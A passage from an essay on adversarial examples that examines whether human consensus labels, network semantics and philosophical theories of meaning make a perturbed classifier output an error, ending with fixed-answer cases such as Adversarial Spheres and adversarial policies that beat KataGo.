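A majority vote among three such raters would be correct 93.9% of the time, and among five, 97.3%. Adding more raters can make the majority as reliable as we like, so a vote among mediocre raters seems able to produce nearly perfect labels.

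The weak point of using human consensus as the ground truth is the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes when something affects them all. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who all become more lenient on a sunny day. Raters who label a picture share more important influences, because they all look at the same picture with similar eyes and similar habits of seeing. A visual illusion that fools one of them will probably fool another.

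Suppose instead that one image in ten is misleading. Each rater is right 90% of the time on ordinary images but only 40% of the time on misleading ones, so the average is still 85%. With nine raters, the majority is right on 99.9% of the ordinary images but only 26.7% of the misleading ones. Overall, it is right on 92.6% of images, and its error rate is about thirteen times what the simple calculation gives. Adding more raters eventually lowers accuracy toward 90%, because an unlimited number would be right about every ordinary image and wrong about every misleading one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) shows that, in general, even a huge group does no better than the proportion of cases in which the shared evidence points the right way, plus half of those in which it points neither way.

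Fine distinctions, such as those between ImageNet's snakes, are a practical case of this. Volkov and colleagues note that majority voting reduces random errors but not the biases that raters share, and they cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels. The 85% figure also comes from ordinary images, whereas an attacker can choose only images that mislead people.

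Even if a panel is right 99.4% of the time, its answer is only weak evidence of the correct label when a very accurate classifier disagrees. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the classifier is also wrong about 0.6% of images, independently of the panel. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and about half the time it is the panel.

All this assumes that there is a correct answer for the raters to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude cases where people's opinions make an answer correct. If the nine raters' vote made the label right, the majority would always be right and there would be nothing to calculate. But somebody who thinks that consensus makes the label right presumably means the consensus of a large population, of which nine raters are only a sample. The same arithmetic then gives the chance that the sample's majority matches the population's. If 85% of the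 population would say "cat", nine people picked at random produce a majority for "cat" 99.4% of the time. Illusions that everybody shares don't lower this figure, because they are part of the consensus. If only 55% would say "cat", nine raters find the population's answer just 62% of the time. Small panels are therefore reliable when nearly everyone agrees, but not for the borderline images that attacks often produce.

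### How benchmark labels are made

ImageNet's makers searched the web for a class name and then asked people whether that class was present in each image, instead of asking them to name what they saw. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows two problems with this method. A label may look plausible until the rater sees the alternatives, so people accepted "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. Many photographs also contain several objects, and the search term determined which one was labelled. The original labels therefore reflect a limited kind of consensus, because people were only accepting or rejecting a suggested label.

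Two studies in 2020 changed the question people were asked. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* gave people several candidate labels for 10,000 images and asked them to choose one for each distinct object. Beyer and colleagues took their candidates from several classifiers and kept the old label wherever all of those classifiers agreed with it. Five raters judged the candidates for each of the remaining 24,889 images, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure. The researchers combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates how often each rater is wrong, rather than simply counting votes. Such a method makes sense only if raters can be wrong about something. For animals, the researchers also counted the old label as a sixth rater, because it indirectly contained expert opinion.

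When a classifier disagreed with the original label and the new labels supported only one of the two, the best classifiers of 2020 were right more often than the original labels. Earlier classifiers had done considerably worse. The best classifiers had been trained to reproduce one set of human answers, yet they predicted people's more careful answers better than that set did. This is difficult to explain if the first set of answers determined which labels were correct.

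In the most recent relabelling, by Volkov and colleagues, seven trained annotators started from scratch, discussed hard cases and revised the class definitions as they went. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the images contained objects of more than one class, and that 3.8% contained nothing from any ImageNet class. These figures depend on the procedure as well as on the photographs. Guo compared the new labels with those from 2020 and found that, for 86% of images, the two sets agreed on whether the original label was right. The share of original labels judged wrong was 11.1% under one set and 15.7% under the other.

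Guo wanted to know what happens when researchers collect the images that classifiers get wrong. All 66 classifiers failed to give the original label for 1,892 images. Among those with a settled new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label. Only 11% were the kind researchers hope to find, correctly labelled images of one object that none of the classifiers recognised.

The reason is a selection effect. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, f the share of images that every classifier fails on, and c the share of the wrongly labelled images that are among them. The share of wrong labels among the selected images is then

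θ = πc / f.

With Guo's figures (π = 11.1%, f = 3.8%, θ = 61%), c is about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives less than 2%, so universal disagreement with the label is about twelve times as likely for a mislabelled image as for a correctly labelled one. Searching for adversarial examples among unaltered photographs selects images by this kind of disagreement, so researchers who do it should check the labels before concluding that the classifiers are wrong.

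CIFAR-10 has much cleaner labels. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected 511,400 human judgments of the dataset's 10,000 test images, about 51 for each image. The resulting label set, CIFAR-10H, records how many people gave each answer. According to Guo, the most common answer differs from the official label for only 0.8% of the images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used the same judgments and found little human uncertainty about more than 80% of the images. But when Guo selected the 13 images that a strict set of classifiers all got wrong, 7 of them had the wrong label.

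*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes a competition that deliberately looked for disagreement. Ten people searched a large photo collection for images that a machine had probably labelled wrongly, and submitted 10,668 different pairs of an image and a proposed label, such as "bird" or "muffin". Raters then judged whether the label applied. The researchers called a pair settled if at least 66% of the raters said yes or at least 66% said no. By this standard, 38.5% of the pairs were unsettled. All six Google classifiers in the test got 710 of the settled pairs (10.8%) wrong.

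"Defeated" here means that the classifiers disagreed with the human consensus, so whether they were wrong depends on the label. Raters rejected "muffin" for 428 of the 539 images submitted under that label. Somebody baked the items in those photographs, so there is a fact about what they were, and a large majority is good evidence of it. For "bird", the raters settled fewer than half of the 2,781 pairs. We can't infer from the competition how often people disagree about ordinary photographs, since the entrants were searching for difficult ones. But adversarial examples also come from a deliberate search, so the high rate of disagreement is relevant to them.

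### Which viewers, and under what conditions

If consensus makes a label correct, someone has to specify whose consensus, and that choice affects the labels. Parrish and colleagues used raters in the United States, India and Canada. For one picture, 92% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters said they couldn't tell. On the constitutive view, the label might be correct in one country and undetermined in the other. If consensus is only evidence, the two groups may have had different information or understood the question differently. The choice between experts and ordinary viewers matters at least as much. Slack and colleagues let crowd workers label digits but labelled German traffic signs themselves because they doubted the workers knew the signs well enough.

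The wording of the question matters too. In a second round, different raters saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was right, which changed the result for 35.8% of the pairs. For an image with the word "fly-catcher" printed in it, 32% of raters asked directly said "bird" and 63% couldn't tell, but 93% of those told that a machine had answered "no" said the machine was wrong. But almost all the changes were between a clear answer and no clear answer. Of about 3,570 pairs with a clear answer in both rounds, only 15 switched between yes and no, so consensus is quite stable where it exists.

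A deeper difficulty is that labels can depend on how long and how closely people look. Peterson and colleagues set no time limit, while the raters in the competition took 5.6 seconds per pair on average. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every object in a photograph. The annotators zoomed in and found a sock and a T-shirt in a picture of a fountain, and the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. The team then changed the rule to cover only what a person notices immediately. The change was sensible, but the sock was in the photograph under either rule. For photographs, a viewing rule determines which facts are worth recording but doesn't create those facts.

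A standard with stated conditions has one advantage over a simple vote, because it allows people to be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues object that a human standard rules out adversarial examples for people. That objection works against the view that whatever people say is right, but not against the view that the right label is the one people give after a long, careful look. On the second view, people who glimpse an image for a fraction of a second can give a label that they would later judge wrong.

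Zooming in can also change what people are judging. In a similar case from philosophy, a red chameleon in a dark room turns green when somebody switches on the light to check its colour. To show people the panda's perturbation, we would have to amplify it, and their consensus label would then apply to a different image from the original.

We might instead let viewers measure the pixels. Comparing the altered panda's pixel values with the original's would reveal the perturbation, but it wouldn't show that the animal was a gibbon. If viewers may calculate anything from the pixels, they may even run the classifier and adopt its answer, and their consensus is then no longer an independent check on it. The constitutive view therefore has to limit viewers to what they can see unaided. This limit is reasonable if the classifier is meant to predict what a picture looks like to people, but arbitrary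 if it is meant to identify animals.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers think it is a mistake to reduce people's answers to one label. This position, known as perspectivism, treats disagreement among raters as information to keep rather than noise to remove by voting. Parrish and colleagues similarly argue that "there is not, and cannot be, one singular 'gold standard'". They recommend recruiting data labelers from the communities a system will affect and recording how answers differ between groups.

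Experimental evidence supports keeping the full set of answers. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the proportions of people who chose each label and compared them with the same types trained on single labels. The networks trained on proportions did better on new images, and their advantage grew as the images became less like the training data. On images from related but unfamiliar categories, such as an ibex where the label was "deer", their accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 49.4% for the networks trained on single labels. They were also harder to attack. If a fifth of viewers take a blurred cat for a dog and nobody takes it for a truck, a network can learn which classes resemble each other.

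This shows that disagreement is useful for training, but not that all the answers are correct. Peterson and colleagues included obvious images to check attention and excluded 14 participants who got too many of them wrong. Anyone who keeps disagreement as data still has to decide which answers are just careless mistakes.

Disagreements between raters differ in what would resolve them. Parrish and colleagues describe a picture of people in white coats, whom raters could not confidently call physicians. The people's employer could tell us whether they were, and the raters' split answers reflect only their lack of this information. Whether a drawing of a bird counts as "bird" depends on how we want to use the label, so more information about the scene won't settle it. And if a photograph contains both a hammer and a screwdriver, two raters who name different tools don't disagree, because both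 are correct and the question allowed only one answer.

Peterson and colleagues treat the share of people who label an image "cat" as an estimate of the probability that it shows a cat. But a split of 70 to 30 could mean that each viewer was unsure, or that seven in ten were certain of one answer and the rest were certain of the other. Either way, the share of such images that really show cats may not be 70%. If viewers go by shape in a population where texture is the better guide, both their majority answer and their proportions will be wrong.

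Errors that all raters share are as much a problem for perspectivism as for majority voting. If every rater mistakes the sidewinder for a viper, there is no disagreement to record, and the image looks like one of the easiest in the collection.

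## What the machine's label means, and whether it can be wrong by its own standard

All the standards considered so far come from outside the network: the animal in front of the camera, the clean image's label, the viewers' answer, the odds in a population of images and the designers' needs. Someone could object that none of them matters if "gibbon" means something different as a network's output than it does in English. The label "Gift" on a German bottle of poison is correct, because "Gift" is the German word for poison. Perhaps the network that labelled the altered panda image "gibbon" has likewise learned its own category and applied it correctly.

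### The argument that the network makes no mistake

The objection rests on three premises:

1. An output is wrong only relative to what it means.
2. A network's output means whatever the trained network responds to with that output.
3. The network responds with "gibbon" to the pattern in the altered panda image.

If all three are true, "gibbon" in the network's sense correctly describes the altered image, and people who call the label an error have mistranslated it.

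Premise 1 is hard to deny. A thermometer that reads 68 in a comfortable room is right if its scale is Fahrenheit but badly wrong if it is Celsius. Premise 3 describes what happened when the attackers added the pattern. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, which has more support than one might expect.

The network produces 1,000 numbered scores, and a separate list, written by people, pairs each number with an English word such as "gibbon". Swapping "gibbon" and "teapot" in that list would not change any of the network's calculations. It therefore seems reasonable to ignore the list and work out what an output means for the network itself from the images that produce it.

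Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a detector whose light blinks when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. From its training, we know only that it responds to some property that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. They call this property S, and it may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. Two networks trained on the same photographs may detect different properties. If we describe the detector only by what it responds to, then we learn more about S when a perturbation changes its output. "Misclassification" is the wrong word for that change, because it assumes that the detector was detecting stop signs.

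The mathematics of an adversarial attack doesn't show that the network was fooled. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the same calculation produces adversarial examples and a popular kind of explanation. Both look for the smallest change to an input that changes the output. For a bank's loan program, that might give "if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have been offered a loan", and we wouldn't say that the higher income fools the program. For a photograph, the result is a list of pixel changes. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to meaning: we understand what an income is, but a single pixel value means almost nothing to us. A defender of the network can add that we say "fooled" because we don't understand the change.

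The defender can also fall back on the claim that the output has no meaning of its own, in which case, by premise 1, it can't be wrong. Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* describes one such account, by the philosopher Frances Egan. On Egan's account, a computing system really represents only the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function, and when we say it represents edges or animals, we are adding a convenient gloss. A system can still make mistakes by miscalculating, but the panda network calculated exactly the scores that its weights determine, so it made no such mistake. To call the network wrong by its own standard, a critic must therefore show that its output means something about animals, and that "gibbon" is false when understood that way.

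### Why a label cannot mean whatever triggers it

Premise 2 has a well-known problem. Cummins (1989), in the chapter *Covariance II*, discusses the simple theory that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose that you often mistake shrews for mice. Shrews then reliably cause your "mouse" thoughts, so the theory implies that those thoughts mean "mouse or shrew" and are true of shrews. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because adding an "or" to the meaning turns every error into a truth. As Cummins puts it, misrepresentation is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content".

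In the argument about the panda, "gibbon" likewise means "gibbon, or panda with this pattern added, or any other image that gets this output". Any output of any network can be redefined this way. A network that labels every image "teapot" would then make no errors. Neither would an untrained network with random weights and 1,000 labels, although it matches the human label only about once in 1,000 tries. Training could not make it more accurate.

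The same argument would make people right too. The raters who took a sidewinder for a viper were right if their word "viper" covered everything that led them to say it. The argument therefore gives the network no better claim to be right than a careless viewer has, and it makes "right" useless for comparing them.

Limiting the label's meaning to its reliable causes doesn't help, because attacks on ordinary classifiers are reliable too. Cummins argues against limiting it to what triggers the output under ideal conditions, because nobody can specify those conditions without already relying on a notion of correct representation. For example, someone who lists "no perturbation" among a classifier's ideal conditions has already decided that perturbations interfere with its proper working.

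The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a cleverer repair. Shrews cause "mouse" thoughts only because mice do, but mice would still cause them if you learned to recognise shrews. Because the dependence runs only one way, the thought means "mouse", and applying it to a shrew is an error. By this test, labelling the altered panda "gibbon" also looks like an error. The network would be unlikely to give it that label if training had not tied the label to photographs of gibbons, but engineers can make a network resistant to many perturbations without losing its ability to recognise gibbons.

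Cummins objects that the result of Fodor's test depends on which change we imagine. Mice still cause "mouse" thoughts if shrews stop causing them because you have learned to tell the animals apart, but not if shrews stop because a mouse-like appearance no longer affects you. The same problem arises for the network. If it recognises real gibbons partly by the pattern that the attacker added, making it ignore the pattern will also make it miss some gibbons. The test gives a clear answer only if we know how much the network relies on that pattern in ordinary photographs.

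### Meaning from the function acquired in training

Most attempts to explain how a representation can be wrong appeal to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. In these theories, a thing's function is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for, and a thing can fail to perform its function. For example, a fuel gauge's function is still to indicate fuel when someone has filled the tank with water, so its "full" reading is false.

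Training is a process of selection, so a network's outputs might acquire functions from it, but it is hard to say which ones. Cummins retells an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske about bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that kills them. Bacteria from the southern hemisphere have reversed magnets, so one moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. If the magnet's function is to indicate water without oxygen, its indication was wrong. If its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, its indication was correct, but following it was fatal in the new location. Premise 2 amounts to assuming that the panda network's function is of the second kind, to indicate the pattern.

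Dretske thought that more complex organisms rule out this choice. Suppose a bacterium also had a temperature sensor and turned in response to either signal. The state that makes it turn wouldn't consistently match the magnetic field or the temperature, but it would match what both are signs of, water without oxygen. Networks resemble this bacterium, since a gibbon's face, outline and long arms might each raise the "gibbon" score. But the score could still mean "any of these patterns". Dretske's answer, for organisms, was that one that keeps learning can always add new signs, so there is no fixed list for the state to mean. That answer doesn't apply to a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

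Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske's theory faces a dilemma. If a state N indicates F only when F was present every time N occurred during learning, so that P(F | N) = 1, then N has a definite meaning, but hardly any state qualifies because learners make mistakes while they are learning. If a looser correlation is enough, there are too many candidates for N's meaning. The state that makes a bird peck at a fly is correlated with flies, prey and small dark moving specks. For the network's label "gibbon", the candidates include gibbons, photographs that people label "gibbon", and patterns common in those photographs.

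The philosopher Ruth Millikan narrows the candidates by asking which one explains why the mechanism survived. In Cummins's summary, a bee's dance is about flowers because flying in the direction it gives has fed bees when there were flowers there. The absence of predators on the way was also necessary, but only as a background condition. Training can be explained similarly, since it kept the weights that lowered the loss, and the loss depended on the labels people had supplied. A pattern in the pixels helped only because it tended to go with the right label. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpreting neural networks, applies the same reasoning to their internal states. It recommends asking what training optimised a state for, because we cannot use correlations in the finished network to distinguish what the state represents from its mistakes.

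On this view, the function of the "gibbon" output is to pick out images labelled "gibbon", and it fails when it picks out a panda. This seems the best argument that the network is wrong by its own standard. But the standard is still partly ours, because people chose the labels. The view also leaves open whether an output's function is to find the animal it names or to repeat the annotators' label. A network that repeats "viper" for the mislabelled sidewinder does the second but not the first.

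### Meaning from later correction

On Buckner's own theory, a representation means whatever the system would probably come to track better through error-correction, if it revised the representation at all. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". Buckner argues that her concept already meant "cat", because she would predictably learn from such mistakes to tell cats from tigers. But if a frog that snaps at pellets as if they were flies can never learn better, it has no concept of a fly in this richer sense, and so does not misapply one.

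Like the frog, the finished panda network will respond the same way every time, returning "gibbon" even if it is shown the same altered image a million times. Engineers could train it further on altered pandas labeled "panda", but Buckner excludes such training because the person supplying the labels would be deciding what counts as correct, which is what the theory is meant to explain. If the engineers supplied "gibbon" instead, the same procedure would move the network's boundary the other way.

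This is a problem for both sides, because the network's output lacks the kind of meaning that could make "gibbon" either mistaken or true. The answer might be different for a network that learns by predicting its own future input. Suppose such a network processes a video of an animal, classifies the animal as a gibbon and predicts that it will swing from a branch. If the animal sits down and chews bamboo instead, the failed prediction gives the network an error signal without anyone having to supply one.

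### Meaning from users, designers and interpreters

Cappelen and Dever hold that we can't find out what an output means by studying a network's internal calculations, just as we can't find out what a person's words mean by studying their neurons. In their main example, a bank's program gives an applicant a credit score of 550. With different training data, the same initial network could have become a program for guessing political affiliation. The number is about credit because of facts outside the calculation, including the program's training on millions of old cases that human credit assessors had scored.

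The panda network has a similar history, because it learned from photographs that people had labelled with the English word "gibbon". If the output gets its meaning from this history, it means "gibbon" in the ordinary sense. Likewise, someone who has only heard of gibbons can call a panda a gibbon and be wrong, because other speakers have given the word its meaning.

A change of users can change what counts as a mistake. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes an American vending machine that accepts quarters. It sometimes also accepts worthless metal discs, which we call a mistake. Its owner then moves it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, coins that such machines cannot tell from quarters. Nothing inside the machine changes, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. The device counts as a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters or discs,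 because of the shared intention of the people who design, build, own and use it.

The same could happen to the panda network. A security company might buy it to look for tampered photographs and count the output "gibbon" for a panda as a successful detection. The calculation would be the same, but the output would now be right. This supports the defender's claim that the calculation alone doesn't contain an error, but it contradicts premise 2. The output would change from wrong to right while its triggers stayed the same, so its meaning must depend on more than its triggers.

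Dennett also applies this reasoning to people. He holds that no hidden fact beyond the best interpretation of a person settles what their thoughts mean, although Fodor, Dretske and others disagree. We can interpret the network either as a gibbon detector that fails on certain images or as a perfect detector of the property S. The first interpretation is easy to state and predicts the network's answers to most ordinary photographs. The second never fails, but nobody can apply it without running the network, so it can't predict the network's answers in advance. Most interpreters therefore have good reason to choose the first, which makes the network's label for the altered panda an error. Someone studying the network's weaknesses may reasonably prefer the second.

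Facchin argues that descriptions in terms of real objects are more than an optional gloss. Networks with different weights, and sometimes different designs, often give the same wrong label to the same altered image. Since the networks' mathematical descriptions differ, Facchin thinks that mathematics alone can't explain the shared error, and that researchers' explanations refer to properties of the objects represented. If this is right, Egan's account leaves something out. Facchin's argument still doesn't establish that the output means "gibbon", because the networks could all be responding to the same pattern in the images, and such a pattern is also part of the world.

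### Whether the training labels say which rule to follow

The training labels may not settle what the network should call a gibbon. The makers of the dataset showed the network which images were gibbons, and it was supposed to continue in the same way. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that examples can't settle what continuing in the same way means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The person's earlier answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

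We can do the same with the dataset. Let "quibbon" apply to gibbons in ordinary photographs and to anything at all in a photograph that carries the attacker's pattern. If no training photograph carried the pattern, every training label fits "quibbon" as well as "gibbon". The number of possible 224-by-224-pixel images has more than 360,000 digits, and the training set contained little more than a million of them. The examples alone are consistent with any way of labelling the rest. (Goodman's related riddle asks which predictions the examples support, whereas Kripke's asks what anyone meant by them.)

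This helps the defender in that a critic can't say the labels alone ruled out the network's answer. But the labels don't show that the network's rule was "quibbon" either, and its later behaviour can't show this without raising the disjunction problem again. Kripke objects to equating what people mean with what they are disposed to answer, because a disposition determines what they will say, not what they should say.

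The sceptic's question also applies to the annotators, who learned the word "gibbon" from a limited number of examples. If nothing determines what they meant, no label is right or wrong for anyone, a conclusion Kripke himself calls "insane and intolerable". If something does determine it, their labels have a meaning that goes beyond the training images. The rule-following problem is therefore no reason to treat the network's category as more definite than ours.

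Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, replies to Kripke by appealing to function: following a rule involves a purpose, but nobody needs to have that purpose in mind. A male hoverfly chases passing females by turning at an angle that depends on how the target's image moves across its eye. The fly has never stated this rule, but its ancestors caught females by conforming to it. A rival rule with an exception for cases that never arose would fit the same history, but the exception would not help explain their success. Similarly, "quibbon" is a poor account of what training selected the network to do, because its extra clause about perturbed images played no part in lowering the loss.

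The hoverfly also suggests why both sides of the argument about the panda can seem right. A fly that chases a thrown pebble has followed its rule about moving images perfectly, but it has failed to catch a female, which is what the rule is for. Similarly, the defender is describing how the panda network works, and it did follow its rule about pixels. But the critic is describing what the network is for, and it failed at the task that explains why training kept the rule.

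### The dispute without the words "correct" and "gibbon"

If the critic and the defender can both be right, they may only be disagreeing about words. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out, and begins with a puzzle from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and James asks whether the man goes round the squirrel. The man passes north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once we agree on these facts, we can disagree only about what "go round" means.

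Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and looking for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about. This remaining disagreement must be part of the original dispute and must not itself be verbal. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about facts. If there is none, it was only about words, unless the banned word was so basic that the language has no other way to express the disagreement. For the panda, we have to ban "correct" and "gibbon", along with substitutes such as "right", "mistake" and "misclassified".

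The two sides can still discuss whether the animal was a black-and-white bear that eats bamboo or an ape that swings through trees. In the published example they both know it was the bear, so they don't disagree. If they had only an altered image of uncertain origin, they might disagree, and the original photograph or a visit to the zoo could show who was right. The question matters because a critic who learned that the animal was an ape would withdraw the complaint.

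They can also disagree about whether the network will return the same output if someone photographs the same animal from the side, crops the picture or saves it again with less precision, and whether another network will return it. Somebody who says that the network "has its own concept" may expect a stable category that extends to new photographs, while a critic may expect the output to change after a small alteration. Both can test their predictions by running the networks, so a dispute that seemed to be about meaning is partly about how the network behaves.

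Predictions about the animal itself are another possible source of error. A reader of the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a concept is an arbitrary label and can't be right or wrong, but that the expectations based on it can. If you take a cow for a horse at night and expect to see a horse when you switch on a torch, that expectation will be wrong. This gives the deflationary view a sensible account of error, but an ordinary classifier only outputs a label and makes no further predictions to check against the bear. A chat system that calls the animal a gibbon and adds that it has long arms and no tail has made claims that we can check.

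Users usually supply the expectations that a classifier lacks. If a zookeeper's feeding system relies on the output, a bear labeled "gibbon" may get a gibbon's diet. The critic and the defender can disagree about whether this will happen, but the answer doesn't depend on what they call the output. Sometimes an institution uses an output as a decision rather than a description. Browne and Swift give bail and loans as examples, where the program's output determines the outcome and there is no independent fact for it to match. Refusing a loan can be unjust or against the bank's rules, but the refusal can't be false in the way that "this is a gibbon" can.

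Suppose the two sides agree about which animal is in the image, what the network outputs for every image they can think of, how training selected its weights and what its users will do. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with two new ones. Let "gibbon₁" mean the ape, and let "gibbon₂" mean anything that makes this network return its gibbon output. Both sides accept that the altered image shows no gibbon₁ and that it counts as a gibbon₂. The defender may insist that gibbon₂ is what the output really means. But if we also ban the word "means", it is hard to find any further fact for them to disagree about, given what they already agree on. Their dispute is therefore verbal, though a dispute between two people who expect different things of the network may not be.

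One possible exception is the use of "correct" to express what the network ought to do. Chalmers warns that banning a basic moral word such as "good" could leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement, and banning "correct" in this sense may have a similar effect. For example, two people who agree about every output may disagree about whether engineers should retrain the network on altered pictures of pandas. An archivist who wants to find photographs of apes will say they should, while a researcher who wants to study how ordinary networks fail may want to leave it alone.

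The choice of words can also have consequences. Suppose a company promises its customers that 95% of its labels will be correct, and the customers ask for refunds after an attack. Even if the two sides agree about every image and every output, a court still has to decide what "correct" means in the contract.

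## Errors where the right answer does not depend on people

When a definition or a rule fixes the right answer, programs that do very well on ordinary inputs still fail if somebody searches for failures. Researchers have found this with geometric shapes, the game of Go, drawn curves and artificial faces. These failures suggest that adversarial errors don't come only from disputes over whose standard to use. How clearly a failure counts as an error depends on which inputs the definition covers.

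### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) devised the simplest test, often called "Adversarial Spheres", in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. The points lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. Anybody can check an answer by adding up the squares of the 500 numbers, which total 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one.

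The researchers trained a network on 50 million random points and tested it on 20 million new ones, and it made no errors. Then they searched for errors with a version of the usual attack that started from a random point and, after each step, moved the point back to its original distance from the centre. This kept the point on its sphere, so the correct label could not change. The search still found errors. On the inner sphere, they were on average 0.18 from their starting points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

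These are errors under all three definitions of adversarial risk that Diochnos and colleagues distinguish, including the one that uses the altered point's own label. The altered point is also a legitimate input, since all points on the same sphere are equally likely to come up.

The labels are wrong because the points are still on their original sphere. This is true regardless of the size of the change, though a distance of 0.18 isn't tiny when the spheres are only 0.3 apart.

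### Why rare errors can be close to almost every point

Errors can be too rare to turn up in 20 million tries and still lie near most points because of the geometry of spheres in many dimensions. On an ordinary globe, the northernmost 1% of the surface lies above about 78 degrees of latitude, and most places are far from it. In 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. So nearly every point is close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Heights above the equator roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.045, and the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations up, at 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10. If a classifier got exactly the northernmost 1% wrong, a typical point would be only about 0.10 from an error.

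A cap is also the best case. Gilmer and colleagues use an older theorem which shows that no other set of the same size lies farther, on average, from the points of the sphere. For any classifier that gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above which a bell curve has a share μ of its area. Reducing the errors from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles this distance, from 0.10 to 0.21. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were close to the maximum. On this problem, the only way to push errors much farther away is to have far fewer of them.

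The theorem doesn't say that a classifier must make errors. To see where they come from, the researchers trained a simpler network whose boundary they could write down exactly. After a rotation of the coordinates, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer" if the total is more than 1. It is perfect if and only if every multiplier α is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although more than 300 of its 500 multipliers were outside that range. For a random point, all the squares are small, so multipliers that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can pick a point where they don't. If α₁ is 1.2, the point with z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere is on the inner sphere, but its total is 1.2 and the network answers "outer".

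With unlimited training points, the same network got all 500 multipliers right and had no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack. The errors are therefore avoidable and come from what particular networks learned.

### A game with fixed rules

Go, a board game far older than computers, isn't open to the suspicion a sceptic may have about the spheres, that researchers chose them because networks handle them badly. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, whatever onlookers think. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, points out that the rules are deterministic and the only reward is a win or a loss at the end.

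In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 search steps before each move. The researchers estimate that this version is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs beat the adversary, so it hadn't won by being better at Go.

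The adversary first lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring and remains confident of victory many moves after it has irreversibly lost. In these games, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

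KataGo seems to be wrong by its own standard here, because its prediction turns out to be false. The estimate might be defended as a good forecast of a game against itself, since KataGo learned to estimate its chances from such games and a copy of itself might miss the capture too. Even then, the moves it chose would be blunders, because they lost a game it could have won.

The same team found another trick that does depend on the choice of standard. An earlier adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon. When both players pass, the game ends, and the scoring rules used for computer Go gave KataGo no points for territory where a few of the adversary's stones still stood. Human players usually agree that such stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo's developers had set it up for the computer rules, so it made a mistake,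 but only by those rules. The ring attack doesn't rely on this difference, because KataGo loses a large group of stones.

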